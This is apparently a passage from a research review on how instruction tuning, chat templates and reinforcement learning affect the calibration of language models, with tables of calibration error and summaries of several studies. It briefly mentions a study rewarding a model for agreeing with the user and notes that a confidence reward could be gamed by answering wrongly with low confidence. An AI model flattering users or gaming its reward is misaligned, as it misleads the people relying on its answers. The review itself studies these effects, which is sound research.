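Comparisons between base and chat models show a much clearer loss of calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked whether the training or the chat template caused this loss. The chat template is the fixed format that marks which words are the user's and which are the assistant's. They tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU in three setups: the base model with a plain prompt, the instruction-tuned model with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned model with its chat template. The table gives the ECE in percentage points.

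| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | Instruction-tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |
| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average and accuracy by 3.7 points. The chat template raised ECE by another 2.7 points and accuracy by another 1.1. ECE rose more for the smaller model in each family. With the chat template, the small Gemma model was right 58% of the time and had an ECE of 42 points, so it must have given almost every answer a confidence close to 1.

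Nearly all the published accuracies are multiples of 1/285, which suggests that the test had 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would have a measured ECE of roughly 3 to 6 points, so most of the base models may be better calibrated than their scores in the table indicate. The 2-point increase for the large Llama model could be chance, but the increases for the Qwen and Gemma models are far too large to be explained by chance.

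The chat template also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked models how confident they were that an answer to a question was right, presenting the answer either as the assistant's own message or as part of the user's. The models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, by an average of 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with a verbal scale. Presenting the model's answer as part of the user's message improved calibration without retraining.

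Base models are well calibrated mostly in their token probabilities. When asked for a separate percentage for each of the four options, they had an average ECE of 39 points, which rose to 55 after instruction tuning and 61 with the chat template. The test is severe because only one option in four is right, so a model that accepts every option with full confidence has an ECE of 75 points.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues treat instruction tuning as a single step, though it usually combines SFT with preference optimisation or reinforcement learning. Their experiment separates the effect of training from that of format very well, but it does not separate the effect of ERM from that of the stages that follow it.

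### Checkpoints saved between the stages

Few model families let researchers separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from those of later training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) notes that in many practical cases only the final model is available, not the checkpoint after SFT. The OLMo and Apertus families are exceptions because their developers published a checkpoint after each training stage.

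Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared the calibration of OLMo 2 checkpoints on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions that the model answers in its own words, and report that all the post-training methods impaired it. If this holds for the SFT checkpoint alone, it is the most direct evidence that ERM causes some of the loss of calibration in a text generator. However, the result comes from one model family and one dataset, and the SFT stage of OLMo 2 uses about 940,000 prompts on many subjects, far more than a typical developer has for a single task.

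The comparison's confidence score, the average token probability, may also be flawed. A model that learns to answer in full sentences adds many predictable words, which can raise the average even if the probability of the answer itself stays the same. In the Canberra example, the full sentence scores 0.83, while the name alone might score 0.40.

Reinforcement learning may harm calibration less in some cases than the simple reward example suggests. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B for two epochs with a reward for agreeing with the user. The ECE was only 0.6 points higher than the starting model's, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$). A longer run or a different reward could have a larger effect.

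OLMo 3 offers a cleaner test because one of its training lines, RL-Zero, skips SFT and starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) both study this line. If the RL-Zero models were as overconfident as those with an SFT stage, ERM could not be a necessary cause. The case against ERM would be much stronger if only the models with an SFT stage were overconfident. A fair test would need several confidence scores, because training that makes a model's samples more alike raises scores based on their agreement even when accuracy stays the same.

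### Correcting a tuned model with its base model

Tan and colleagues also used the difference between base and tuned models to correct confidence estimates. The tuned model generates an answer, and the base model computes the probability it would have assigned to each token of that answer, given the same question. The average of these probabilities is the confidence. The method needs no labelled answers, but it needs a second model of the same size.

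Another version uses less compute because it avoids running the second model. It trains one linear layer to convert the tuned model's final features into those of the base model, then passes the result to the base model's head. The table shows the ECE for the tuned OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights. Temperature scaling is the only method in the table that uses labelled answers.

| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | SQuAD | MMLU |
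|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned model's own probabilities | 21.2 | 44.0 | 36.4 | 44.6 | 24.7 |
| Base model reads the answer | 2.7 | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| Linear conversion to base features | 3.1 | 27.1 | 19.7 | 23.9 | 5.3 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 5.9 | 17.1 |

The first two rows are based on the same answers, so full sentences and predictable words cannot explain the difference between them. Later training raised the probabilities of the words in these answers beyond what accuracy justified. But part of the drop in the second row may come from style, because a base model gives lower probabilities to phrases typical of a chat assistant whether or not the answer is right.

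The linear conversion did almost as well as the base model, so the tuned model's features seem to retain much of the information behind the base model's better-calibrated confidence. Mai and colleagues found something similar in image networks, where features stayed useful while the logits went wrong. The language-model result is also evidence against forgetting as a full explanation of overconfidence, although the conversion layer learns from the base model and could restore some of what the tuned model had lost.

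On three of the five datasets, the base model's confidence still left an error of 16 to 23 points, and temperature scaling did much better. So base models are not well calibrated on every kind of question, at least when confidence is measured by average token probability. A developer with labelled answers from the right source should probably use those first. But Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, note that a temperature fitted on one dataset often does not suit another, so a correction that needs no labels is more attractive for a model that must answer all kinds of questions.

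Supervised training can also help improve calibration. After preference optimisation, *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fine-tunes the model again with a loss that accounts for calibration. Jin and colleagues combine cross-entropy on labelled examples with a second objective that favours less concentrated predictions. Both report better calibration, which suggests that the loss, the data and the length of training matter more than whether a stage is supervised.

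### Commercial models on hard and easy questions

Outsiders can measure the stated confidence of most commercial models but cannot compare their training stages. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and two open Llama models. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while 79% of their answers were right.

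The average combines opposite errors. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 58.6% right, but underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension, where their accuracy was high. Only the smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, did not show this underconfidence.

To vary difficulty while keeping the task the same, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. Each model also stated the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the actual probability from official life tables. For the narrowest range, the models stated 34.2% on average, but the actual probability was 9.6%. The models tended to be underconfident on easier versions.

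The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on this task. They averaged 53.5% confidence and a score of 54.2%, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and a score of 52.8%. The reasoning models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty far more accurately.

Overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is not evidence for any particular training method. Michael and colleagues note that people show the same pattern, and that it arises whenever confidence follows accuracy only imperfectly. Suppose a model's confidence is always halfway between 75% and its accuracy. However it was trained, its confidence would be 85% on easy questions with 95% accuracy, which is 10 points too low, and 65% on hard questions with 55% accuracy, which is 10 points too high.

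The study also lacks base versions of the commercial models for comparison, and companies rarely publish enough about their training to show the effect of each stage. The reasoning models differ from the chat models in size, age and computation per answer as well as in training. Even a comparison with base versions would not be conclusive, because stated confidence depends on what the model has learned to write about itself.

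Reinforcement learning can directly train a model to state calibrated confidence. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained reasoning models to state their confidence before and after working on a problem. For the later statement, the reward includes $1-(p-c)^2$, where $p$ is the stated confidence and $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because squared error is a strictly proper loss, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is right. *CALIBER* also rewards right answers separately, because a model could otherwise do well by giving wrong answers with low confidence. For a model with 7 billion weights, the method reduced ECE on mathematics problems by 52.5% compared with the best method that asks for confidence only once. Rewarding only right answers favours certainty instead, so a commercial model's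 stated confidence may depend far more on its rewards than on its supervised stage.
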